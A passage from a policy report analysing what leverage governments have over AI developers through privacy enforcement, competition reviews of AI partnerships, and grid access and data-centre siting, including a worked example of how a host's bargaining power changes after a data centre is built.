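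Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) stopped another use of personal data for AI training in November 2026. In late October, X's new AI agent, Grok Bot, had begun collecting training data about people other than its users, such as friends in a user's holiday photographs. X confirmed that it had suspended this at the DPC's request, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*. The DPC was also talking to a second, unnamed company that planned to train on agents' data but had not started, The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ* reported. A regulator that steps in this early can influence a training run before the developer has paid for it.

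Large fines have taken much longer to have any effect. The DPC has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines on companies of all kinds but collected barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Companies don't have to pay until an Irish court confirms the fine, and they can contest it for years. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine on Amazon because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality. A developer can reasonably treat such a fine as a distant and uncertain cost. A ban or an urgent court application can disrupt its plans within days, which probably explains why OpenAI and X gave way so quickly.

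### Privacy terms and safety terms

The completed cases made developers more open about their data and gave people more control over it. None of them led to a test for dangerous capabilities or a duty to halt a risky release. Masking names in Facebook posts makes a model less likely to reveal somebody's address, but it doesn't make the model worse at finding flaws in software or explaining how to grow a dangerous virus.

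Privacy law overlaps with safety terms in a few places. Companies must keep personal data secure, so if a model has memorised such data, the duty should extend to protecting its weights from theft. Companies must also report data breaches to the authorities, usually within 72 hours, but this rule wouldn't apply if an AI agent broke into a computer system without exposing personal data.

The misuse of Grok's image tools led a privacy regulator to investigate harm from a model's outputs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that in late 2025 and early 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real people, including at least 23,000 images of children. The Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry in February because the pictures involved the personal data of Europeans. The European Commission is investigating the same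 scandal under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms. Privacy law can address this harm because the victims are identifiable, but it would be much harder to apply to a model that helped someone design a weapon.

An authority could not lawfully avoid this limit by letting a company use personal data only if it met an unrelated demand. Suppose the DPC let Meta use Facebook posts only if Meta allowed AISI to test whether its models could help people make biological weapons. The GDPR gives the DPC its powers to protect people's rights over their data, and any measure it takes must be necessary and proportionate to that purpose. The test would not protect the data rights of the people who wrote the posts, so a court would very probably strike down the condition.

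### What ministers can and cannot trade

Ministers could not make that offer either, because the GDPR forbids members of a data protection authority to take instructions from anyone. The EU's Court of Justice has enforced this independence strictly. In 2010 it ruled that Germany had broken EU law by placing some of its regional authorities under state supervision. An Irish minister who promised Meta an end to an inquiry in return for a data centre would have no power to keep that promise.

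Independence may nevertheless make the authorities' own threats more believable. A minister who blocks a popular product has to answer for lost jobs and angry businesses, while a data protection commissioner has a legal duty to act and no election to win. Governments can influence the authorities indirectly by helping to choose their leaders and set their budgets, but this is too slow and uncertain to use in a negotiation with one company.

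Lawmakers can change the rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in its digital omnibus package. The proposal would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI, subject to the same balancing of interests. It would also give people an unconditional right to object, which the EDPB's opinion treats as an optional safeguard. Developers that tried to keep sensitive data, such as information about health or religion, out of their datasets could lawfully keep any that remained if removing it would take disproportionate effort. The proposal would also narrow the definition of personal data, which could put some datasets outside the GDPR. In February 2026 the EDPB urged lawmakers to reject the narrower definition.

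The Commission put these changes in a separate bill from its amendments to the AI Act, and they take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text. The changes would give developers legal certainty and make it harder for regulators to argue that training on personal data is unlawful in principle. In return, the Commission asks developers for privacy safeguards but sets no terms on safety.

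## Can competition law reach partnerships between AI developers and large technology firms?

OpenAI and Anthropic depend on a few larger companies for money, computing power and customers. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by early 2025 and was for years its only supplier of computing power. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Google also owns part of the company. A government that could block or change such a deal would control something the developer badly needs.

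Competition authorities can review a partnership if it counts as a merger, and they can correct the conduct of a dominant company whether or not it has made a deal.

### When a partnership counts as a merger

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, can review a deal only if one company gains some control over another. The lowest level of control is "material influence", the ability to sway a company's commercial policy. The next level is the power to decide that policy, and the highest is outright legal control. Moving up a level counts as a new merger.

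The deal must also be big enough. In 2024 the target needed a UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together had to supply at least 25 per cent of some product or service in the UK, with the merger adding to that share. In January 2025 the turnover threshold rose to £100 million, and Parliament added a test for very large companies, under which the other party needs only some link to the UK. The CMA has four months after a qualifying deal is completed, or after it learns the material facts if that is later, to start an in-depth investigation.

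A company can gain material influence over an AI developer without buying many shares. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) explains that a contract for computing power or distribution may be enough if it makes the developer dependent, for example by ruling out other suppliers. Microsoft's deal with Mistral fell far short of material influence, because its €15 million of bonds would have converted into less than 1 per cent of the shares and Mistral bought most of its computing power elsewhere. The CMA decided on 17 May 2024 that it had no jurisdiction. Hirst's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* (2024) reported that technology companies were still uneasy, because the dependency test was so vague that almost any investment could come under suspicion.

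Hiring another company's staff can also amount to a merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost the whole team of Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, and licensed its technology. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats this as a merger because the team could continue its work inside Microsoft. To reach the 25 per cent threshold, the CMA measured visits to chatbot websites and counted ChatGPT's visitors as Microsoft's. It cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because Pi had few users and rivals did not see it as much of a threat.

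On 27 September 2024 the CMA decided that Amazon's investment in Anthropic fell outside its merger rules. Anthropic's UK turnover was below £70 million, and the CMA could find no product of which the two companies together supplied a quarter (*Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024). It therefore never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. The same deal might well qualify now, because Anthropic would have passed the current £100 million turnover threshold in 2025 if Britain had provided only about 9 per cent of its foreign revenue.

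The CMA closed its case on Google's stake in Anthropic on 19 November 2024 because the stake met neither the influence test nor the turnover test (*Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, 2024). On influence, Google had no votes and no board seat, other investors had similar rights to be consulted, and Anthropic had spread its purchases of computing power to avoid depending on one supplier.

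### The review that came too late

The Microsoft–OpenAI partnership was the most important of the five and took the longest to review. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft hired him and offered jobs to his staff, but he returned to OpenAI within days. The CMA suspected that Microsoft now controlled OpenAI and began asking questions on 8 December.

*Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA's decision of 5 March, found that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not decide its policy. Microsoft had learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before the public did, and it was only one of several forces behind his return, since most of OpenAI's staff had threatened to resign. OpenAI had also found other investors and was free to buy some of its computing power elsewhere.

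Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019. By then, the CMA's deadline for acting on the 2019 investment had passed, and only a further increase in control would have counted. In 2019 the CMA had seen no reason to investigate a company that was selling nothing in Britain. An authority that waits until a start-up becomes important may therefore lose the power to review the deal that made the start-up dependent on a larger firm. The CMA can look again if Microsoft's control increases.

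Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ran into a similar problem. In November 2023 it found that Microsoft had probably gained significant influence over OpenAI in 2019, but that OpenAI then had no substantial business in Germany. A year later it decided that the Inflection deal was in principle a merger, though Inflection also did too little business in Germany for a review.

The European Commission can review a partnership only if the investor gains lasting control, a stricter test than the CMA's. For a few years the Commission tried to reach deals involving small companies by accepting referrals from national authorities that could not review the deals themselves. The EU's Court of Justice ended this practice on 3 September 2024, in a case about the gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests. Within weeks, seven member states that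 had asked the Commission to review Microsoft–Inflection withdrew their requests. Some countries, including Italy and Denmark, can still call in small deals under their own laws and refer them to the Commission. Italy did so with Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai, which the Commission cleared in December 2024.

### Rival assistants on WhatsApp

Authorities can act against a dominant company's conduct without waiting for a deal. Meta used to allow ChatGPT and other assistants on WhatsApp, but it banned them from 15 January 2026, leaving only its own Meta AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of stifling competition*. In February the European Commission formally accused Meta of abusing a dominant position. Meta replied that people could find chatbots in app stores and on websites, according to AFP's *EU warns Meta it must open up WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots*.

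Meta then offered access for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said rivals could not afford it. On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five days, according to Stan's *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029 at the latest, and a breach could cost Meta up to 10 per cent of its annual revenue. Meta said it would appeal, as Chan reported in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

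The Commission's investigation excludes Italy because the Italian authority has its own case. The authority opened it in July 2025 and in December ordered Meta to suspend the ban, which had not yet taken effect.

Other AI developers gained the most from these orders. Half of the complainants in Brussels were American AI companies, and Meta protested that OpenAI would get for free a service that European businesses pay for. The Commission gave OpenAI access to millions of Europeans, but it could not have asked for safety terms in return, because it was enforcing a rule against Meta rather than doing OpenAI a favour.

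### Special rules for the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has drawn objections from Washington, sets standing rules for "gatekeepers", including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It covers listed services such as search engines, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing, but the list does not include AI models. The Act therefore applies more readily to developers' partners than to developers. In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether to apply it to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2026 it opened proceedings on how Google must give rival assistants access to Android features and share search data with them.

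Britain's equivalent, in force since January 2025, lets the CMA give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct. The company must have entrenched market power and a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in Britain. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in search, and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covers the AI answers in Google's results but not the Gemini assistant. In January 2026 the CMA proposed letting publishers keep their work out of Google's AI answers.

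At its second-quarter pace, Anthropic would have about $39 billion of revenue in 2026, enough to pass the worldwide turnover test. Proving that it has entrenched power would be much harder while several developers sell competing models.

### Could a merger condition require safety testing?

The CMA's primary duty is to promote competition for the benefit of consumers, and any remedy it imposes on a merger has to address the harm to competition. A condition requiring a developer to let AISI test its new models would not restore any of the lost competition, so it would be as open to challenge as an unrelated condition imposed under privacy law.

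Competition law can address safety in some limited cases. Competition authorities consider quality as well as price, and safety can be part of quality. If customers chose Anthropic because its models were safer, and a merger threatened that competition on safety, a remedy could try to preserve it. The rules for companies with strategic market status can also serve "trust and transparency", which might justify requiring a company to tell users how often its AI's answers are wrong. It would be much harder to use that aim to justify testing whether a model can help somebody make a biological weapon.

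A different British law, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, is a better fit. It lets ministers block deals or attach conditions on security grounds, and AI is one of its sensitive sectors. A minister could plausibly require a buyer to protect a model's weights from theft. But the risk must come from the change in control, so ministers can't use the Act to address a model that is dangerous whoever owns shares in its developer.

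More competition could make the safety problem worse by speeding up development. OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft when the company relaxed its exclusivity over OpenAI's computing power, and could then pursue Stargate, a data-centre venture with an initial budget of $100 billion. A competition authority would normally welcome that, even though it might trouble people worried about the pace of AI. But more rival models would also make a government's threat to exclude any one developer more credible.

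### What a review costs the companies

Large AI developers and their investors have reason to take the threat of a merger review seriously, even if a review could never produce a safety condition. The UK's CMA blocked Microsoft's $69 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard in April 2023, although both companies were American. It cleared the deal that October only after Microsoft agreed to give up important streaming rights.

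Long reviews are also a burden. The OpenAI review took 15 months and involved large volumes of internal documents, according to Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*. During the review, Microsoft gave up its observer seat on the board of OpenAI's parent non-profit and renegotiated its exclusive supply of computing power. The CMA relied on the new supply terms when it closed the case, but did not claim to have caused either change. OpenAI's need for more computing power than Microsoft was supplying explains the new terms at least as well as the review does.

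The reviews also uncovered information about the partnerships. The CMA did not learn of a side letter giving Google special rights at Anthropic until it was investigating Amazon. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft could materially influence it, but later gave examples of how Microsoft used its position. AISI would not automatically benefit from these disclosures, because they concerned commercial control rather than dangerous capabilities and British law restricts what the CMA can share.

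All this gives companies a reason to stay on good terms with the CMA, but it gives ministers little to bargain with. Ministers cannot promise that the CMA will clear a merger in exchange for a safety agreement. The CMA can block a merger only if companies choose to do a deal, and it loses that chance once it has cleared the deal or its four months have passed.

### Growth and the CMA's independence

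In January 2025 the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, removed the CMA's chair for not sharing the government's strategic direction, according to JD Supra's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda*. His interim replacement had once run Amazon's British business. The OpenAI case closed six weeks later, and Silicon UK's *CMA Drops Microsoft’s OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus* connected the two in its headline. The timing may point to political pressure, but the CMA had already let the other four AI deals through before the chair's removal, and its legal reasons in the OpenAI case are detailed and plausible.

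The government's plans for the law are stronger evidence of a change. According to Osborne Clarke (2026), it proposed in January 2026 to set fixed criteria for material influence and share of supply, and to replace the independent panels that decide in-depth merger cases with board committees. Paul, Weiss' *UK Government Consults on Sweeping Reforms to the Mergers and Markets Regimes* notes that share of supply had given the CMA jurisdiction in more than three-quarters of its initial merger investigations over the previous three years. The CMA used that test to establish jurisdiction over the Inflection deal, and tighter criteria could make such a case harder to bring.

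The CMA (2026) now describes attracting investment and giving businesses confidence as a core part of its strategy. It welcomed the proposals as refinements and warned against anything more sweeping. Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat* expects the CMA to remain willing to intervene in deals centred on Britain that seriously threaten competition. It may be less willing to intervene in partnerships between two Californian companies, or between a Seattle company and a San Francisco one, because these are not centred on Britain.

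## What can a government ask for in return for energy and data-centre sites?

A large data centre needs a grid connection, affordable electricity, land, planning consent, cooling and specialised chips. Ministers can speed up planning decisions, subsidise electricity and move a project up the queue for a grid connection by working through regulators and network companies. They have much less control over wholesale electricity prices, and private owners usually hold the land. Cold weather makes cooling cheaper, which Chatham House counts as an advantage for Sweden, Finland and Canada. Most of the chips come from Nvidia, whose exports the US government controls, so a middle power cannot promise them.

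### Britain's offer

Britain has about 2 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity, according to *Data centres*, a House of Commons Library briefing by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station. The government estimates that Britain will need 6 GW for AI by 2030. Companies have asked to connect about 315 data-centre projects totalling 73 GW, according to the energy regulator's count, cited by Anthony at GridteamAI (2026) in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*. Queues can delay a project by up to 13 years, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft отказалась от аренды мощностей в ЦОД Nscale из-за задержек с электроснабжением*. The Commons briefing also quotes research by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, which found that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States.

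The government has responded with five AI Growth Zones, areas that can support data centres of more than 500 megawatts. A site of that size gets an electricity discount of £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in north-east England (Baker McKenzie, 2026). A Scottish site running at full power all year would save about £105 million. Mondaq reports that the government estimates a saving of up to £80 million a year and expects the zones to deliver power up to five years sooner.

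The earlier connection is probably worth more to a developer than the discount. *Curate* (2026), a consultation paper from the energy regulator Ofgem, proposes a commitment fee to deter speculative projects. The fee would be £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt, or roughly 2.5 to 7.5 per cent of average capital costs, according to Mondaq's *Connecting New GB Data Centres*. Those figures imply that a 500 MW site costs about £4.75 billion. A discount of £80 million a year is less than 2 per cent of that, whereas a five-year delay could leave a developer short of computing power for several generations of models.

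In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, attached conditions to faster grid connections for data centres (Woollacott, *Data Centre Covenant*, 2026). HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) sets five tests that "strategic" data centres must meet to qualify for extra help. They must pay the energy costs they create, invest in the surrounding area, meet environmental standards, create jobs and strengthen Britain's security. In return, ministers may reserve grid capacity for a project, give it capacity that other projects have surrendered, or help it connect before 2030, according to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *The UK Government's Data Centre Covenant Explained* (2026).

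Most of these are investment terms, and the jobs are few. Clark and colleagues report that a £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland should create 400 permanent on-site jobs. The security test comes closest to a safety term. Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026) says it covers secure computing for the National Health Service (NHS) and other public services, information-sharing with the National Cyber Security Centre, and cyber standards above the usual baseline. None of the tests covers which AI models run in the building or whether anybody has checked them for dangerous capabilities.

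### France, Norway, Canada and Ireland

France has far more electricity to spare than Britain. In 2024 it exported a net 89 terawatt-hours, an average of about 10 GW, which is more than Britain's whole target for 2030. The French state also owns EDF, which runs the country's nuclear reactors, so French ministers can bargain over power more directly than British ministers can. France is building a campus with Abu Dhabi's investment fund and Nvidia, with a planned capacity of 1.4 GW.

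Norway has hydropower and a cold climate, but its grid is running short of capacity. Nscale, a British data-centre company, wants to build a site of up to 1 GW at Hemnes in the north. Before it could, other projects would have to drop out of a queue that is already full, according to *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* (Valle, 2026).

In Canada, the provinces control most decisions about electricity. Quebec's government must approve any new connection of 5 MW or more. In 2025, Alberta's grid operator limited large new connections to a total of 1,200 MW until 2028, although companies had requested more than 16,000 MW. A federal minister who wanted to trade Canadian power for safety terms would need the provinces' agreement.

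By 2024, Ireland's grid operator had gone further and stopped offering new connections to data centres around Dublin, a policy it expected to keep until 2028. Data centres used 22 per cent of the country's metered electricity that year, and the refusal was credible because connecting more of them would have put everyone else's supply at risk. In December 2025 the regulator allowed new connections for companies that provide enough generation or storage to match their own demand. Ireland's example shows that a host country can make technology companies accept expensive conditions, although Ireland used its position to protect the grid rather than to make AI safer.

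### Stargate in Britain and Norway

OpenAI announced Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nscale and Nvidia. Nscale would provide the chips and OpenAI would rent them. OpenAI committed only to "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in early 2026 and perhaps 31,000 later, according to Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK*. The companies named only one site, Cobalt Park in north-east England, which had about 35 MW of data-centre capacity. OpenAI apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project, according to a Guardian investigation described in Stan (2026), *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*.

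The British government put Cobalt Park in a Growth Zone, with its promise of cheaper and faster power, and said the zone could attract £20 billion of investment. The campaign group Spotlight on Corruption learned through a freedom of information request that this figure was an estimate of the spending needed to use the site's electricity supply, and that no company had committed the money. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026), whose author advised on the group's report, adds that the region's ten large data centres had received planning permission six months before the government announced the zone.

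OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026 and said it would go ahead when "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI hits the brakes on Stargate UK infrastructure project, citing energy costs*. About two weeks earlier, the government had declined to give developers open access to copyrighted works for training. Bill McCluggage, a former government IT official, told Computer Weekly that the pause might be a way to press ministers for clearer support. If so, the site gave OpenAI leverage over the government. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, thought energy costs and OpenAI's stretched investment plans were more likely reasons. The project was still on hold in October.

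Another project announced the same week has lost its main tenant. Microsoft had agreed to rent Nscale's £2 billion data centre at Loughton, near London, which would have drawn 50 MW at first and up to 90 MW later. The investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to the local authority urging approval, and it granted planning permission in mid-2026. But the government did not secure electricity for the site, which the grid operator did not expect to supply until the 2030s. Microsoft has since ended its contract, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026), though Microsoft has not said that the power delay was the reason. Nscale says it remains committed to the site.

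Norway's project is going ahead, but OpenAI's role has shrunk. In July 2025, OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian investment company Aker announced Stargate Norway, near Narvik, with an initial capacity of 230 MW that could grow to 520 MW. OpenAI considered renting about half of the initial capacity but never signed a final deal, according to *CNBC*, Liberal.gr's summary of the American broadcaster's reporting. Microsoft took the space instead. OpenAI now plans to get computing power in Norway through Microsoft, from which it had already promised to buy $250 billion of cloud services. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that builders have contracts for three buildings with a combined capacity of 100 MW and expect to finish them in 2027.

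Norway will get a data centre, but ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* mentions no subsidy or conditions from the Norwegian government. Local politicians had little chance to bargain. Klassekampen's *Tek-herrenes norske eventyr* (2025) reports that before an extraordinary meeting, Narvik's councillors knew only that it concerned an "industrial investment", and that they had to sign a confidentiality agreement and hand back their papers afterwards.

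Neither the Covenant nor the published accounts of Stargate UK, Loughton and Narvik include a safety term covering AI models. Companies keep most of the contracts confidential, so these could include such a term. But a government that had won the right to test OpenAI's models in exchange for electricity would have strong reason to announce it.

### Who a site condition binds

If Norway attached a condition to the Narvik site, it would apply first to Nscale, which owns the data centre. Nscale rents capacity to Microsoft, and Microsoft sells computing power to OpenAI. Norway could require each company to pass the condition on to its customers, but Microsoft could avoid this requirement by serving OpenAI from another country.

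Planning permission is a particularly poor way to impose a safety term. In England, planning conditions must be relevant to planning and to the development itself. A condition can limit noise from cooling fans, but it almost certainly can't require a company to let AISI examine a model. Ministers have more freedom to set terms when they offer something extra, such as a discount or priority for a grid connection, because a company can decline the offer and still build.

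They could use that freedom to set conditions on who may use the computing power. For example, a site might receive priority only if its owner agreed to exclude any frontier developer that had refused testing by AISI. Microsoft would then have to keep such a developer's models off the site or go without the early connection. Ofgem's proposals would help officials apply this rule, because they would require data-centre projects to show that they had a credible end-user. The rule would also have to cover the tenant's customers, since a cloud company could name itself as the end-user.

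### How hosts lose out to each other

A developer with several possible sites can also choose the one with the fewest conditions. Suppose a developer needs only one site, and a site in Country A would be worth $100 million a year to it and a site in Country B $90 million. Country A asks for a safety term that would cost the developer $30 million a year, and Country B asks for nothing. The developer would keep $70 million a year in A or $90 million in B, so it would choose B. Country A could have asked for a term costing up to $10 million a year, even though its site is worth ten times that. If B then offered a subsidy of $15 million a year, A couldn't ask for anything.

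The two countries could protect themselves by agreeing to set the same condition. If both required the $30 million term and neither offered a subsidy, the developer would choose A and still be $70 million better off than with no site. Each government would have to resist undercutting the other, which is hard when a minister wants to announce jobs.

Britain and Norway have taken a small step in this direction. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits the two governments to exploring secure hosting for each other's public computing and to sharing methods of testing AI. The statement is not legally binding, and it sets no common conditions for data centres.

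A wider European agreement would still not cover American sites. Nscale is building a very large campus in West Virginia with its own gas power station, which it expects to open at the end of 2027, according to *Nscale bygger gigantdatasenter i USA med eget gasskraftverk for 640 mrd* (Sævold, 2026).

### If power becomes scarce

Hosts would have much more leverage if developers could not find enough electricity at home. Chatham House considers it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, even in the United States, and suggests that it may give middle powers more potential leverage than any other input to AI. *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025) cites an estimate that the United States had added only about 1 GW of generating capacity a year since 2010, compared with 50 GW a year in China.

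Local opposition is making American sites harder to build as well. Before the November 2026 elections, residents of ten states were due to vote on at least 41 local proposals to delay, ban or restrict data centres, and newly elected Democratic governors have since called for an immediate moratorium. *FT*, The Insider's summary of Financial Times reporting, says that Nscale's West Virginia site, which is central to a $45 billion contract with Anthropic, has met construction delays and protests, and that Microsoft gave up an option to rent several hundred more megawatts from Nscale in Texas. Microsoft evidently thinks it can do without some of the power on offer.

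European hosts can benefit from an American electricity shortage only if they have electricity available. A British site that must wait until 2033 for power is a poor alternative to a delayed site in West Virginia. France is better placed because it already produces a surplus. Britain's strongest asset is its authority to decide which of 315 projects connects first, which it can use now, before building any new power stations.

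Tighter security would probably be the easiest condition to obtain. A host could require guards, background checks on staff and strict limits on network access, which would make it harder to steal a model's weights. Developers want this protection anyway, so it adds little to their costs. A bill described in the UK government's *Data centres* would give Britain a legal basis for such conditions. It would require larger data centres to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks, and the communications regulator Ofcom would supervise them.

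A host could also demand access for inspectors, who could check the security measures, see who was renting large blocks of chips and ask whether a customer was carrying out a very large training run. The inspectors would need access to the model itself to judge whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, so the host would also need a testing agreement signed by the developer itself.

The host government could also reserve some of the computing power. Five per cent of a 500 MW site would be 25 MW, which the government could divide between hospitals, universities and AISI. This would let AISI run more tests on its own machines, though it would still need developers to hand over closed models or give it remote access to them. The site's owner would lose rent from other customers on the reserved capacity, so it is likely to resist this more than security rules.

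British ministers could probably add conditions like these to the Covenant without a new law, because the scheme is voluntary and the government has promised to keep its tests under review. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) warns that conditions on development may deter investment. The risk is greatest at sites like Cobalt Park, where OpenAI had committed to very little and would have lost almost nothing by leaving. It is smaller where a company urgently needs a connection that only the government can bring forward. Ministers should ask for any safety term before they grant that connection.

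## Does a government's position improve once a data centre is built?

Raymond Vernon's theory of the "obsolescing bargain" suggests that ministers can wait, because a host government's position gets stronger after a foreign company has spent its money. Vernon set out the theory in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), drawing on a study of 187 of the largest American multinationals. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) explains that he had natural resources in mind.

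A mining company that has not yet invested can choose among several countries and often has skills the host lacks, so the host offers it generous terms. Once the company has dug a mine, it can't move it elsewhere. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) describes how the host's view of the deal also changes. Local firms learn the business and could replace the foreign company, while profits that may be larger than anyone expected go to the parent company abroad. The government decides it is getting a poor deal and demands more, from higher taxes to ownership of the mine.

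### Copper in Chile and oil in Canada

In 1971 Chile nationalised the American company Anaconda's Chuquicamata and Salvador copper mines, along with Kennecott's El Teniente and Cerro Corporation's Andina (Multinational Monitor, 1982). *Multinational Corporations and the Politics of Dependence* (Moran, 1975) describes how a country can decide to take control of an industry when it realises that outsiders are determining its future.

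Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, which helped it get nearly full compensation. Anaconda had no Chilean allies, and Chile took its mines without paying. According to Eden and colleagues, Moran concluded that a company can protect itself by reducing its exposure and making seizure more damaging for the host country.

Norman Gall reports Moran's argument that Chile also took the mines at a bad time, because copper was becoming plentiful as demand from the Vietnam War subsided and new mines opened. A government would make a similar mistake if it waited until computing power was plentiful before demanding more from data centres.

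Canada's National Energy Program, a 1980 plan to increase Canadian control of the oil industry, is closer to what a middle power might face today. Foreign oil companies could not move the oil, but they defeated the plan by enlisting the US government, moving drilling rigs out of the country and cancelling new investments, according to a study that Eden and colleagues cite.

### Why factories were harder to squeeze

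*Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power explained the outcomes well, but it did not shift steadily towards the host as it did in mining. Hosts could gain power where the technology was mature and the industry was not closely tied into global production. Where the technology kept changing and production was spreading across borders, the company's power eroded very slowly and could even grow. AI data centres are much closer to the second case.

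Two other studies reviewed by Eden and colleagues reach similar conclusions. Mexico had the most power over foreign carmakers before they entered, because they wanted access to its market. The carmakers gained power once they had strong ties to local suppliers and dealers. In India between 1973 and 1985, foreign companies with more advanced technology and larger investments were better able to protect their original terms.

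Eden and colleagues therefore replace Vernon's single entry deal with a "political bargaining model", in which companies and governments negotiate repeatedly over many policies, often for a whole industry at once. The outcome depends on what each side wants, what it has that the other values, and constraints such as earlier contracts, treaties and the company's home government. Vernon's theory is a special case of this model, and applies best when a company's assets are trapped and the company has little new to offer.

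### Which parts of a data centre are trapped?

Vernon and his successors studied mines, oil and factories, so applying their theory to AI is an extrapolation. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) similarly argues, though without the detailed calculation below, that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into data centres in its territory than with one serving it from another continent. It adds that hosting a data centre does not give a government control of the models trained there, and that any model running there will fall behind without updates from its developer.

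A data centre's land, building and grid connection cannot move, but the owner can ship the chips out, and the developer can copy its model to another site and serve the same users from there. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing power in 2025, and the EU had less than 5 per cent, so many developers would have somewhere else to run a model. Local sites could become harder to replace if more customers need very fast responses, for example to control industrial robots, and some privacy laws already require data to stay in the country.

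Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends $10 billion on a site. IT equipment, mostly chips, makes up about 80 per cent of a data centre's capital cost, according to Bank of America research cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so it would account for $8 billion. An invented split of the remaining $2 billion might be $0.2 billion for land, $1.2 billion for buildings and cooling, and $0.6 billion for the grid connection and electrical equipment.

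Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that owners replace chips every four years, so the example writes off the $8 billion evenly over that period. In the example, the land, buildings and connection together lose $100 million in value each year. Moving the chips abroad would leave them idle for three months, a sixteenth of their working life, which would cost the owner $500 million.

The table shows how much the owner would lose by abandoning the site, in billions of dollars.

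| Time since opening | Land, buildings and grid | Chips | Loss if the host keeps the chips | Loss if the owner takes the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening day | 2.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 year | 1.9 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 years | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| 4 years, before any replacement | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 years, no new chips | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
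| 5 years, new chips after year 4 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 2.0 |

The host government's leverage is greatest when the chips arrive, usually at the end of construction, and then declines until the owner buys more. If the host could stop the owner from removing the chips, the amount the owner has at stake would fall from $10 billion to $1.6 billion over four years. If the owner could remove them, it would never have more than $2.5 billion at stake.

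Chip lifetimes are uncertain. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, reports an investment firm's claim that the hardware can become worthless in as little as three years. Other companies keep it for up to six years before replacing it. If the original chips had a six-year life, they would still be worth about $2.7 billion after four years.

These figures also leave out the income the site would earn. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data centre with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so three idle months could cost almost $600 million in revenue. The grid connection may also be worth far more than it cost, because getting another can take years. An owner with no other powered site for its chips therefore has more to lose than the table shows.

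### How much could the host take?

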